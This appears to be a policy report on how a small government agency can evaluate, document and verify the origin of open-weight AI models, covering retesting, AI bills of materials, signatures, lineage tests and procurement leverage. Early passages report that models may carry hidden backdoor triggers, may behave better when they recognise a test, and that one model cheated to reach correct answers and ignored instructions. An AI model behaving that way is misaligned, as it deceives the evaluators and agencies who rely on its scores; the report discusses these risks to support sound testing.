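The Ferry Office's staff have no wish to misuse the model, so the greater danger for them is an undetected fault. Suppose the Office has the model summarize 300 old accident reports, and every summary includes the cause. If the model omitted the cause 1% of the time, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The Office can therefore be fairly confident that the true omission rate is below 1%, provided that future reports resemble the old ones.

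That reasoning fails against a hidden trigger. Someone who plants one picks a phrase that ordinary reports do not contain, so even 30,000 correct summaries would reveal almost nothing about it. In a joint investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. The committees were arguing for tighter rules on Chinese models, but the technical point applies to a model from any country. In *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page that uses CAISI's new name, NIST assigns the centre to look for back doors in the systems of adversary countries. No known method can prove that a large model has no back doors. A monitor on the model's activations, like the one Anthropic's researchers built, would at best raise an alarm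 when the trigger appeared in use.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Researchers reported in 2025 that leading models could often tell test conversations from real ones, though less reliably than people could. A model that follows its rules only when tested would get a misleadingly good score. The Ferry Office can reduce this risk by making the test look like ordinary work. For a month, it could have the model summarise real reports as they arrive while investigators keep writing their own summaries, and then compare the two.

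Cheating also distorts scores. GLM-5.3 cheated to reach some correct answers, and in separate tests it ignored instructions (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Unless testers read how the model reached its answers, they will mistake shortcuts for skill. They can read an open-weight model's full working, but few small agencies have staff with the time to do it.

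### When to test again, and who pays

A fixed file does not change by itself, so an agency has no need to repeat the same test every month. It should test again when something else changes:

- the file, because the developer releases a new version or someone fine-tunes or compresses the old one;
- the setup, such as the standing instructions, the search tool or the program that runs the model;
- the work, for example when the Office starts using the model on injury claims as well as accident reports;
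- the known attacks, since a model that resisted every public jailbreak in July may not resist one that someone publishes in October.

New versions of a model can differ a great deal. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2, using the same base model and changing only the later stages of training. Z.ai reports in *GLM-5.3* that the new model scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on benchmarks for exploiting flaws, and that cyber ability grew faster than it expected. An agency that had approved GLM-5.2 could not have relied on that approval for GLM-5.3.

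CAISI has kept up reasonably well with the leading Chinese developers. It published its GLM-5.2 report 22 days after the release, and its GLM-5.3 findings about three weeks after the weights came out. An agency that waits for such a report is delayed by less than a month. However, CAISI could test only a few of the enormous number of derivatives on Hugging Face.

Taxpayers pay for CAISI's evaluations. In FIPS 140 testing, the vendor hires the laboratory, but the developer of a free model has little reason to pay because it has no sale to protect. If a company hosts the model for an agency, the contract can require the company to pay for a new test whenever it changes the model file. If agency staff download the model themselves, the agency pays for everything. GSA used to offer USAi to agencies for free but now plans to charge for it, according to GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments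 Impacting Contractors*. A fee may tempt a small office to skip the trial, which would save very little compared with the cost of choosing a bad model.

### One central test or many local ones?

If testing is centralized, one body tests a model and every agency reuses the result, as agencies do with FedRAMP assessments. This could save a lot of money. In a hypothetical example, a thorough security evaluation costs $200,000 and a test on an agency's own documents costs $10,000. Twenty agencies would spend $4.2 million if each did both, but $400,000 if they shared one security evaluation and each ran its own document test.

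A central tester can also hire people whom the Ferry Office could never attract, and it can keep good benchmarks secret across many evaluations. Its results are comparable because it tests every model on the same tasks under the same rules. But it has to choose those tasks for the whole government. CAISI's evaluations include nothing on accident reports, poor scans or the names of ferry parts. A mistake would also affect every agency at once, and officials who see a central approval may stop checking models themselves.

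Each agency can test models for its own use, so that the tests fit its work. GSA built USAi partly to let agencies do this. GSA's clause also gives an agency that buys a hosted model the right to run its own assessments. But agencies are short of skilled evaluators, and few agencies would know how to construct a hijacking attack. Twenty weak tests of the same model would also cost more than one good test, and their results might contradict each other.

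A central body should test a model's resistance to hijacking, its hacking ability and whether it shows signs of tampering, because these depend mostly on the model file. Accuracy on particular documents depends on the task, and only the agency using the model can test it well. Security also depends partly on the setup, because a hijacked model that can send email is more dangerous than one that can only write a summary. The agency should therefore repeat a few of the central body's attacks on its finished system.

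To make reuse safe, the central body would have to publish the fingerprint of the file it tested and all its settings. If the fingerprint matched that of the Ferry Office's own copy, the Office could rely on the central security results and spend its time on the 300 accident reports. If its copy were a compressed or renamed derivative, the Office would have to repeat a short version of the security tests. In either case, it would have to decide for itself how many errors to accept, and it should accept far fewer if it used the model to choose which ferries to inspect than if it used it only to write summaries.

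## Can a buyer require and check a model's documentation and origin?

A central test result helps the Ferry Office only if the Office knows which model file it has and which model that file comes from. Publishers and sellers of open-weight models often don't say. A buyer can check that a file has not changed since a named publisher signed it, and can often confirm that one model descends from another, but it usually cannot confirm what data the developer used in training. A purchasing rule is therefore most useful if it requires the seller to document its own work on the model.

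### What an AI bill of materials records

An AI bill of materials extends a software bill of materials (SBOM) to models, datasets and the links between them. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) lists SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP, as two of the main formats. Version 3.0 of SPDX has separate profiles for AI models and datasets. CycloneDX can list a model as a component and include a model card in its entry. Pepe and D'Amici (2026), in *AIGen*, point out that few tools can fill in standard records automatically.

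In May 2026 CISA and its counterparts in the other G7 countries agreed on what such a record should contain. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) sorted the fields into seven groups: the record itself, the system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. For each model, the record should list the producer, version, licence, training methods, file fingerprint and any earlier model that the developer fine-tuned or distilled to make it. For each dataset, it should give the data's source and indicate whether the data includes personal information.

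Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) points out that the guidance is voluntary, unlike parallel duties in the EU's AI Act. It also has gaps that matter to a buyer. Whoever writes the record may put "unknown" for the fingerprint if they do not have the file. The performance fields cover resistance to attack and matters such as uptime, so there is no separate field for accuracy scores.

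Suppose an invented company, Example Models, fine-tunes an invented open-weight model to summarise accident reports. A shortened CycloneDX entry might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "supplier": { "name": "Example Models" },
  "name": "accident-summariser",
  "version": "1.2",
  "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c...e41b" } ],
  "licenses": [ { "license": { "id": "Apache-2.0" } } ],
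  "pedigree": { "ancestors": [ {
    "type": "machine-learning-model",
    "name": "example-base-8b",
    "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "41d7...0a93" } ]
  } ] },
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": { "datasets": [
      { "type": "dataset", "name": "public-accident-reports-2005-2024" } ] },
    "quantitativeAnalysis": { "performanceMetrics": [
      { "type": "summaries that omit the cause", "value": "2%" } ] }
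  }
}
```

The "hashes" are fingerprints, and the "ancestors" entry names the base model. The table shows which fields the Ferry Office could check if it had the file.

| Field | Can the Office check it? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | Yes | Compute it from the Office's own copy |
| Evaluation result | Yes, if the supplier shares the test | Run the test again |
| Supplier | Yes, if the supplier signed the file | Check the signature |
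| Base model | Partly | Compare the weights with those of the named model |
| Licence | Partly | Read the base model's licence and look for conflicts |
| Datasets | No | Trust the supplier |

The Office could download and read the public accident reports, but it could not tell whether Example Models had used them, or had used other data as well. *AIBoMGen* (2026) attributes this partly to common training platforms, which cannot verify which datasets and code went into a model. The paper proposes producing a record of both automatically during training. That would work for a company's future models, but it cannot recover the history of an existing model.

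### What a signature proves

A matching fingerprint is weak evidence if the record and the model come from the same website, because an intruder who replaced the file could replace the record too. Digital signatures address this. *Sentry* (2025) describes how they work in Sigstore, a system for signing software. For a model, the steps are:

1. The publisher's program computes a fingerprint of each file in the model's folder and puts the fingerprints in a list.
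2. The program computes a single fingerprint of the list and signs it with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher holds.
3. The publisher logs in to an existing account, and a certificate service issues a certificate linking the matching public key to that account.
4. The program records the signature in a public log, where the publisher can look for signatures that it did not make.
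5. The Ferry Office downloads the folder, recomputes the fingerprints and uses the public key to check the signature. It also checks that the account named in the certificate belongs to the publisher it expected.

If the last step succeeds, the Office knows which account signed the files and that nobody has altered them since. The Open Source Security Foundation has published a specification for signing models in this way, and Nvidia signs the models in its catalogue, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026). Buyers still have to set up the check themselves, so an agency can download a signed model without checking the signature.

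A signature does not show how the publisher trained the model. A developer that planted a hidden trigger could still sign the weights, and the signature would be valid. The signature also does not carry over to a derivative. Anyone who fine-tunes or compresses a model produces new files that need a new signature, as *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) explains. The new signature identifies who made the change, but it does not prove that they started from the model they named.

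This matters for compressed models, which many people run instead of the originals. Liu and Tsai (*What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of compressed models in GGUF, a popular format for running models on ordinary computers. They asked whether an outsider could repeat the compression from the published information and get an identical file. If so, the outsider could show that the person who compressed the model had done nothing else to it.

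None of the 198 collections recorded enough information to rebuild its files exactly. The main gap was the software environment, including the compiler and its arithmetic settings, for which GGUF has no field. These settings matter because compression rounds the weights, so tiny differences in arithmetic can change the stored values. For four of the collections, Liu and Tsai worked out two missing details, a compiler setting and how much each part of the model was compressed. They then rebuilt seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor.

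The problem is therefore largely poor record-keeping, which a purchasing rule can fix. Debian, a free operating system, shows that exact rebuilds are possible, with over 96% of its packages passing continuous tests. Even an exact match would prove only that the weights were compressed as claimed, and would not reveal tampering before compression.

### How much publishers write down

Publishers who host a model on Hugging Face can name its base model on the model's page, but this is optional and nobody verifies it. *TensorDex* (2026) covers all 2,751,212 models on the site in March 2026 and reports that 74.2% had no information about the model's family. Among the most downloaded fifth, 54.3% had none. Some of these models have no base model because their makers trained them from scratch, so the figures overstate how many publishers omitted this information.

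Some publishers name the base model in the text of the model card instead. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) describes a simple program that ranked the model names on a card by order of appearance and found the right base model in 54.3% of 2,055 test cases. An official reading the card could do as well, but would still lack a reliable answer for nearly half the models.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 67% of models had a model card and that the median card was 238 words long, which leaves little room to describe training data, known failures and test results.

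*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) provides the best evidence on what publishers leave out. The study used an automatic tool to generate records for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads, then counted how many records contained each kind of information.

| Information | Share of records |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Training or other datasets | 39.4% |
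| Training settings | 25.4% |
| Known technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety risks | 9.8% |

The tool may have missed information that publishers wrote in ordinary prose. It found evaluation metrics in none of the 97,940 records, which is hard to believe because many model cards include benchmark scores. The study therefore gives no usable figure for how often publishers omit evaluations. Its figures on limitations and safety risks may also be somewhat low.

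Nearly every record had something in its description field, but only 211 descriptions went beyond placeholder text. Placeholder text would easily satisfy a purchasing rule that only required every field to have an entry. Of the models linked to both a research paper and a declared dataset, 49% had listed limitations, compared with 7% of those with neither. An agency choosing between similar models could reasonably treat a published paper as a sign of better documentation.

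Dataset declarations are much rarer across the whole site. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, cite an earlier audit in which only 7.1% of models declared their training datasets in the site's metadata. For models that did declare them, Jewitt and colleagues traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application that used the model. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence.

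Even where the dataset, model and application all had licences, the terms often changed. Permissive licences, which allow almost any use, were kept from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, but every type of licence that imposed real obligations was kept in fewer than 7%. For example, the licence for StarCoder, a model that writes computer code, forbids certain uses, but 314 of the 321 applications built on it that declared a licence dropped those terms.

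These figures do not count legal violations. Application developers can often put their own code under a permissive licence while the model inside keeps its original terms. Jewitt and colleagues also compared labels, not full legal texts, and their sample left out the many models that declare no data. Still, a buyer who read only the application's label would miss the restrictions on the model. The Ferry Office should ask for the licences of both the product and each model inside it.

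### Testing a model's ancestry

If the record is missing or the Office doubts it, someone can compare the model with its suspected parent. Researchers look for similarities that survive fine-tuning. Fingerprints don't work for this, because changing any weight produces a completely different fingerprint.

Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, built a free tool that checks whether one model was derived from another without downloading the whole model. It reads weights from the same positions in both models as two lists of numbers, x and y, and computes their cosine similarity, (x·y)/(|x||y|). The result is close to 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model stays close to its parent. A compressed copy of the open-weight model Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and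 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool combines this measure with three others and takes about two minutes for a model with seven billion weights.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 15 models whose developers had documented their origins, comparing each with eight possible parents. It identified all 13 related pairs and raised no false alarms on the other 107. This is a good result, but the sample is small. If the pairs are treated as independent, the result is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 2.8%, or with the tool missing up to a fifth of related pairs. The tool recognises only the 37 base models in its database as parents, and a developer who wanted to hide a model's origin might be able to defeat it.

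A dispute in 2025 showed why it matters who runs such a test. An anonymous group claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) describes the kind of test the group used, which measures how widely the weights are spread in each of a model's attention layers and compares the resulting pattern with another model's. The correlation between the two models was 0.927, while unrelated models usually scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied the claim, the published analysis disappeared, and no neutral body was in a position to repeat it.

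The Pangu score was suspicious but did not establish that the model was derived from another. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) warns that similar weights alone do not prove descent, since models trained independently can share some of these patterns. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most existing methods rely on experimentally chosen thresholds and offer no statistical guarantees. An agency should therefore question the supplier about a high score, but not terminate a contract on that evidence alone.

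Weight comparisons cannot detect distillation, because the smaller model does not inherit the larger one's weights. Researchers have tried to detect it from the models' answers, with mixed results. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) reports a trial of one such test on seven models, three trained on another model's answers and four unrelated to it. The test ranked the related model above the unrelated one in only two of the 12 possible pairings, a score of 0.167 where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Seven models are too few to reject the method, but a buyer should not rely on it.

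Detection is more promising if the original developer watermarked its model's text with a hidden statistical pattern. *Watermark Basins* (2026) describes a way to look for traces of the watermark in a suspect model through its online service. Rewriting the watermarked text before training weakens the test, and so does further fine-tuning. Probably few of the models an agency might buy were trained on watermarked text from a developer who would help with the check.

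If the Ferry Office buys a hosted service, it never sees the weights, so it has to test the answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) builds on the observation that a fine-tuned model's answers usually stay closer to its parent's than to those of other models. The method in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) uses the probabilities that the model assigns to words, which common hosting programs can supply but a host may not offer to customers. *Stemma* (2026) describes a test that needs only the suspect model's text replies. It assumes that nobody has altered the model or its interface to evade detection, which is reasonable if the host is careless but not if it is dishonest.

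### Renamed models in American products

In their report of 20 November 2026, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned that anyone can download a model once, change it, rename it and build it into other products that never disclose its origin. They found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of this use is hard to track. They pointed out that a physical component, such as a radio on a phone mast, is much easier to find and replace than a model.

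The committees examined three companies, which they called "illustrative, not exhaustive". One of them, Anysphere, makes Cursor, a popular tool for programmers. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Customers could not tell this from the product's name. The public found out only after an independent developer identified the base model, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

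The delivery company DoorDash told the committees that it had authorised and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those on which it had spent at least $5,000 in computing and running costs. It said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, though it could move most other uses almost immediately. DoorDash had paid no Chinese developer for these models, so an outsider could not have found them in its purchase records, but the company could count them when Congress asked. Companies may be able to report their use of open-weight models fairly easily, even when that use is hard to see from outside.

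The committees grouped some of their proposals under the heading "Know What Is Running". *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the 12 recommendations include a standard for recording where models come from, an AI bill of materials, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work. The ban would depend on the other two, because an agency cannot exclude a model that it cannot identify.

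The committees were concerned about China, but a record of origin would be useful whatever the country. If researchers found a hidden trigger in an American base model, agencies would need to know which of their products contained a renamed copy. An AI bill of materials would let them search for those products, just as an SBOM lets them search for software containing Log4j, but only if the sellers had filled in the base-model field truthfully.

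### What to demand of a reseller

OMB and GSA ask sellers for almost no proof of a model's origin. A purchasing rule could require more from resellers, meaning companies that host someone else's open-weight model or build it into a product, because they have the model file and could lose the contract.

For each model that handles an agency's data, the rule could require the reseller to supply:

- the fingerprints of the file it runs and of the file it started from;
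- the name of the base model, with the result of a lineage test if the reseller got the model from anyone but the original developer;
- a record of every change the reseller made, including the fine-tuning data and the exact compression settings;
- its own signature on the finished file;
- test results for the finished file, not just for the original.

The reseller controls everything on this list, so the list meets the standard contractors proposed in the dispute over GSA's clause. Most of the items would take little work. A program can fingerprint and sign a model automatically, and the lineage test takes minutes. The test results would take the most work, but a responsible seller needs them anyway. A publisher who gives a model away has no reason to do this work for the Ferry Office and may never know the Office exists.

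The rule should accept "unknown" as an answer for some fields but not others. A reseller may not know what data the original developer used, and requiring an answer would either exclude most open-weight models or encourage guessing. The reseller could write "unknown" there and list what it had checked. It should have to provide the fingerprint, since it can compute one from the model file on its own machines.

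Specific answers are also easier to enforce than general ones. If Example Models named the wrong base model, a lineage test might expose the error, and a knowingly false entry could lead to a suit under the False Claims Act.

Sellers may object that their choice of base model is a trade secret. GSA's June draft let suppliers leave trade secrets out of their documentation, and a company in Anysphere's position might want to use such an exception. An agency could keep the name confidential, as it does with other commercial information, but it should still require the seller to provide it. There is a precedent for asking contractors to trace components. Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025) advises companies seeking work on Golden Dome, the US missile defence programme, to prepare bills of materials that document components throughout the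 supply chain.

A contract for a hosted service needs extra terms, because the Office cannot fingerprint a file on the host's computers. The contract could require the host to return word probabilities for a set of test questions. The Office, or a central body such as CAISI, could then run its own copy of the named model and compare the results. Hardware or settings could cause small differences, but a different model would usually cause larger ones. The contract could also require special hardware that signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. This could give stronger proof but would limit the choice of hosts.

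If the Office's staff download a model themselves, they have to write the record. They can note the website, date and fingerprint, check any signature, run a lineage test and save a copy of the model card in case the publisher edits or deletes it. They should do the same each time they fine-tune or compress the model. If someone then reports a flaw in a base model, the Office can look up whether its copy descends from that model.

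## Do government purchases carry enough weight to change what developers do?

A reseller that wants the Ferry Office's order will probably agree to fingerprint its model and record its changes. But the developer decides how to train the model, which tests to run before publishing it and what to write on the model card. A purchasing rule affects those decisions only if the developer wants something from the government.

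Governments have sometimes changed a whole market through their purchases, and at other times they have struggled to get compliant products even for themselves. A purchase is more likely to have wide effects when:

- the government buys a large share of what the supplier sells;
- the supplier sells one product to all its customers, so a change made for the government reaches everyone;
- complying costs the supplier little;
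- the buyer checks what it receives and rejects products that fail.

Few purchases meet all four conditions.

### Safer Windows settings for the Air Force

In the early 2000s the US Air Force ran thousands of different configurations of Microsoft Windows, partly because its commands had signed as many as 38 separate contracts for software and support. Lopez's *New agreement will strengthen network security* reports that in most places technicians installed security patches one computer at a time, which took months. The Air Force and the NSA found that poor settings and missing patches had enabled 85% of the successful attacks on military and civilian Windows systems at the time. Nextgov's *Lessons From A Software Revolution* (2010) adds that secure settings could have prevented nearly all of them.

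In November 2004 the Air Force replaced the old contracts with one agreement covering about 525,000 computers. It was worth $509 million over several years, according to Route Fifty's *Microsoft pact with Air Force could be model for DOD* (2004). John Gilligan, the Air Force's chief information officer, expected to save $100 million but said security was the main reason for the deal. He wanted Microsoft to deliver Windows XP with secure settings already in place. Microsoft's government affairs staff in Washington objected that the request intruded on the company's prerogatives. Its chief executive, Steve Ballmer, agreed quickly, according to a press account that Schneier quotes in *Secure Version of Windows Created for the U.S. Air Force*. Microsoft had already started work on a safer configuration, so the request required little extra work.

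The Air Force was a small customer by Microsoft's standards. The whole contract equalled about 1.4% of the company's revenue for its 2004 financial year, and the payments were spread over several years. The Air Force could still get what it wanted because the change cost Microsoft little and the Air Force asked for it while negotiating a big order.

The Air Force then cut the time it took to patch its computers from 57 days to a day and a half, according to Lieutenant General Michael Peterson, Gilligan's successor, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Peterson was responsible for the programme, and his figure does not measure break-ins.

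Extending the settings to the rest of the government was harder. In March 2007 OMB told all agencies to plan to adopt a standard configuration for Windows XP and Vista by February 2008, and NIST (2008) based the XP version on the Air Force's. Software vendors that signed contracts after June 2007 had to supply applications that ran on the standard configuration (InformationWeek, *White House Sets Single Security Configuration For Windows Computers*). By August 2008 Dell and Hewlett-Packard were delivering computers to the Air Force with the settings already in place (Route Fifty, *FDCC model branches out*, 2008). Yet three years after OMB's order, no agency had fully adopted the configuration (Dark Reading, *Fed Agencies Failing On Desktop Security*). GAO reviewed 24 major agencies and recommended that 22 of them do more.

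It is less clear that private customers benefited. The headline of a 2009 Nextgov article complained, *Microsoft offers secure Windows ... but only to the government*. In *IRL* (2009), a post on Microsoft's security blog, an employee denied that the company had made a special version for the government and said that anyone could build a locked-down Windows XP. But private customers had to do that work themselves, while the Air Force received its copies already locked down. The purchase apparently did not change the standard product.

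### Accessibility rules that agencies rarely check

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy, build and use technology that people with disabilities can use, such as websites that work with a screen reader. Agencies have had to meet detailed standards since 2001. Many vendors sell agencies the same software they sell to other customers, so the rule could in principle improve products for everyone.

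In *General Services Administration Publishes Annual Governmentwide Section 508 Assessment* (March 2026), the U.S. Access Board acknowledged that the government still falls short of its legal obligations. In GSA's *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report*, 60 agencies averaged 1.96 out of 5 for how well their technology met accessibility standards. They scored 3.44 for purchasing practices but 2.00 for testing products and fixing faults.

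Agencies wrote accessibility requirements into contracts more often than they enforced them. In the survey, 48% almost always included the requirements when they asked for bids, but only 30% almost always checked what the contractor delivered, and about a quarter rarely or never checked. In the past year, agencies had tested 5% of the software they owned or operated, and 47% of the tested software fully met the standards.

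GSA found that the accessibility of the technology an agency had tested had no meaningful correlation with the agency's purchasing score, but a moderate correlation with its score for testing and fixing. About 70% of agencies set no deadline for fixing faults, but most of those that set one usually met it. Putting a requirement in the contract therefore seems to achieve little unless someone tests the product and follows up.

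Agencies assessed themselves to produce these figures, and those that tested more of their technology tended to report worse results. Many of the items were web pages and documents that agencies may have made themselves, so the scores reflect agencies' work as much as vendors'.

GSA's findings on vendors' paperwork apply more directly to AI. Vendors often supply a report on how accessible their product is, much as model developers supply a model card. Agencies told GSA that these reports were inconsistent or unreliable, so their staff had to check the claims themselves. Eight agencies had also approved 979 purchases under an exception that lets them buy the product that best meets the standards when none meets them fully.

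### Green buildings in California

The strongest evidence that purchasing rules change private behaviour comes from construction. LEED is a US non-profit's certification scheme for buildings with features such as low energy use. In the 2000s some California cities required new municipal buildings to meet a green standard, nearly always LEED, but did not require this of private builders. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) tested whether private builders in those cities adopted LEED faster.

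Cities with such rules tended to be larger, richer and greener, so simply comparing them with other cities would have been misleading. Simcoe and Toffel started with 735 cities and matched 26 that had adopted a rule with 180 that had not, based on population and the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a hybrid whose owners tend to care about the environment. The two groups then also looked similar in income, education and other characteristics not used in the matching.

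Between 2001 and 2008, each year under a rule was associated with about 2.1 more private buildings registered for LEED. Simcoe and Toffel describe this as a 30% increase, because the average total over the whole period was 7.4 per city. Neighbouring cities with no rule of their own also had a 12% gain compared with similar cities elsewhere.

The number of architects, engineers and other professionals who had passed the LEED exam also rose, by about 22% in cities with a rule and 10% in their neighbours. Simcoe and Toffel think the rules broke a deadlock in which builders hesitated to plan green buildings without trained professionals, and professionals hesitated to train without customers. City projects gave the professionals their first customers, and private builders could then hire them. The data fitted other explanations less well. If the rules had worked by making people aware of LEED,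 they should have had more effect in greener cities, but they did not.

When Simcoe and Toffel compared trends before and after the rules, the estimate for the cities that adopted them was positive but not statistically significant, while the estimate for neighbouring cities was significant. They also did not measure whether the new buildings used less energy.

Conditions in construction were unusually favorable for government purchasing rules to influence the market. Governments accounted for 26% of US spending on maintenance and repair construction. The extra design work and paperwork for LEED certification cost about $30,000 for a typical project, and owners of certified buildings could charge 3% to 5% more rent. Cities also followed their own rules, registering more municipal buildings for LEED than similar cities without such rules. Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their result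 to markets where the government buys little.

### How big a customer is the government for AI?

Federal agencies are small customers for the largest AI developers. The $3.3 billion in federal AI awards that Schoemaker reports for 2022 was less than 3% of Meta's revenue that year. Federal AI spending has probably grown a lot since then, because agencies bought few language models in 2022. But the Pentagon's four large AI contracts from 2025 had a combined spending ceiling of only $800 million.

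In 2025 GSA also made deals under OneGov, its programme for negotiating one price for the whole government. OpenAI charged each agency $1 for a year of ChatGPT, Anthropic offered Claude for $1, and Google charged 47 cents for Gemini. These prices suggest that the companies wanted federal users much more than revenue from these sales.

OpenAI has since replaced its flat fee with charges based on how much text the models process. Agencies now pay half price, with no minimum spend, according to *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026). OpenAI also waives its usual fee of $15 per user per month. The deal covers state, local and tribal governments too, about 23 million people in all. The Anthropic and Google deals were due to expire at the end of September, according to *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* (Robles, 2026).

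More than a million government employees already had access to ChatGPT when OpenAI announced the new deal. If each of them had paid the waived fee, OpenAI would have earned $180 million a year, compared with total revenue of about $13 billion in 2025. Usage charges could bring in more, but the government would probably still account for little of OpenAI's revenue.

A very low price also weakens enforcement. The $1 deal ended before GSA's AI clause took effect, but the clause's 25% cap would limit decommissioning costs on a $1 order to 25 cents. Billing by use gives agencies more money to withhold. Because the new deal has no minimum spend, an agency can also stop using ChatGPT and try another company's model.

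Government and private users are more likely to get the same product with open-weight models than with most software. A developer usually publishes the same weights for everyone, so any tests it runs to attract federal users are also useful to private users if it publishes the results. A company that sells a closed model can keep a separate version for the government, as Anthropic did in 2025 with its Claude Gov models for national security agencies.

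Some requests cost developers much more to meet than others. Any developer can publish a fingerprint and fill in a model card, so these requests are similar to the Air Force's. A thorough test of hacking ability needs specialists and hardware, and changing how a model is trained could cost far more. Federal buyers are therefore more likely to get better documentation than different training.

The green-building case suggests another way for purchases to influence the market. If agencies regularly paid for model evaluations, more firms might train people to do them, and private companies could then hire those firms. The agencies would need to be large customers of the evaluators, but not of the model developers. Private demand might not follow, though, because owners of LEED-certified buildings could charge higher rent, while a company that pays for safety tests may get no comparable reward.

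Schoemaker is more optimistic about direct influence. He argues that the US government effectively made its cybersecurity framework a worldwide standard because it is a major customer of many top companies. That is plausible, but companies could also have adopted the framework because it was free and useful, and the two causes are hard to separate without a comparison like Simcoe and Toffel's.

### What open-weight developers want from the government

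| Developers | Examples | What they want from the US government | What might influence them |
|---|---|---|---|
| US companies that also sell services or chips | Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI | Contracts, and freedom to publish weights | Contract terms, and the prospect of regulation |
| Chinese companies | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai | No federal sales to protect | Perhaps the choices of American companies that host their models |
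| Non-profit and academic groups | Allen Institute for AI | Research money and computing power | Conditions on grants |

US companies have the most reason to follow federal purchasing rules. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Nvidia, which profits when more people run any model on its chips, has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, a US start-up that published its first open-weight model in October 2026. A young company like Reflection might value a federal customer much more than Meta would.

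The larger companies probably care more about regulation than about federal sales. In July, 32 companies and industry groups published a letter that more than 230 companies eventually signed. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of released weights and modified versions are hard to trace, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). They asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. Some of them might agree to document and test their models better to avoid a law, even if federal contracts alone were not worth the trouble.

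Chinese developers have little reason to accept American contract terms. A government contract with an American company that hosts their models does not change this, because the host cannot make DeepSeek describe its training data or run more tests before its next release. If hosts chose models partly on the quality of their documentation, Chinese developers that wanted American users might improve theirs. There is no evidence yet that this has happened.

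Non-profit developers usually depend on grants. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia together committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI to build open models for science. Grants can carry conditions, such as publishing test results and training data, and these could influence developers that sell nothing in the same way that contract clauses influence vendors.

### Excluding models by country

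Governments can also ban their own use of a product. This doesn't require the developer's agreement, so agencies can do it even when the developer sells them nothing.

The first bans followed DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025. Within weeks, Texas and New York barred DeepSeek from state government devices, and Australia and Taiwan restricted it on government systems. Much of the concern was about DeepSeek's app, which stored users' data in China. This concern does not apply when an agency downloads the weights and runs them on its own computers. The argument for banning the weights too is that the model might have hidden behaviour or give politically slanted answers.

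Two bills would go further than the Defense Department's existing ban on DeepSeek's models. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced one of them, the China FIREWALL Act, on 1 October 2026. As Zhou describes it, the bill would stop federal agencies from using or buying AI models from "foreign entities of concern". Agencies would have to remove such models from existing systems and could not buy software that relies on them. There would be limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

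Section 1651 of the Senate's draft defence act for fiscal 2027 would make the Defense Department ban models from a list of companies that includes DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Baidu and Tencent. The ban would also cover derivative models made by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging, so a company could not avoid it by renaming a Chinese model. Enforcement would be difficult, because weight comparisons cannot detect distillation.

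*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate's armed services committee had each passed a version of the defence act by mid-October. Congress passes a defence act every year, so Section 1651 is more likely to become law than a separate bill would be, though negotiators could still remove it.

Agencies can also favour some countries without banning others. OMB tells them to prefer American AI, and GSA's clause limits foreign control.

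Neither bill would stop private companies from using Chinese models. ChinaTechNews' *The AI Race Between Washington And Beijing Continues* (2026) attributes the models' popularity in the United States to low prices and a shrinking performance gap. But Zhou expects the bills to discourage companies that serve federal agencies, defence contractors or regulated industries from using them.

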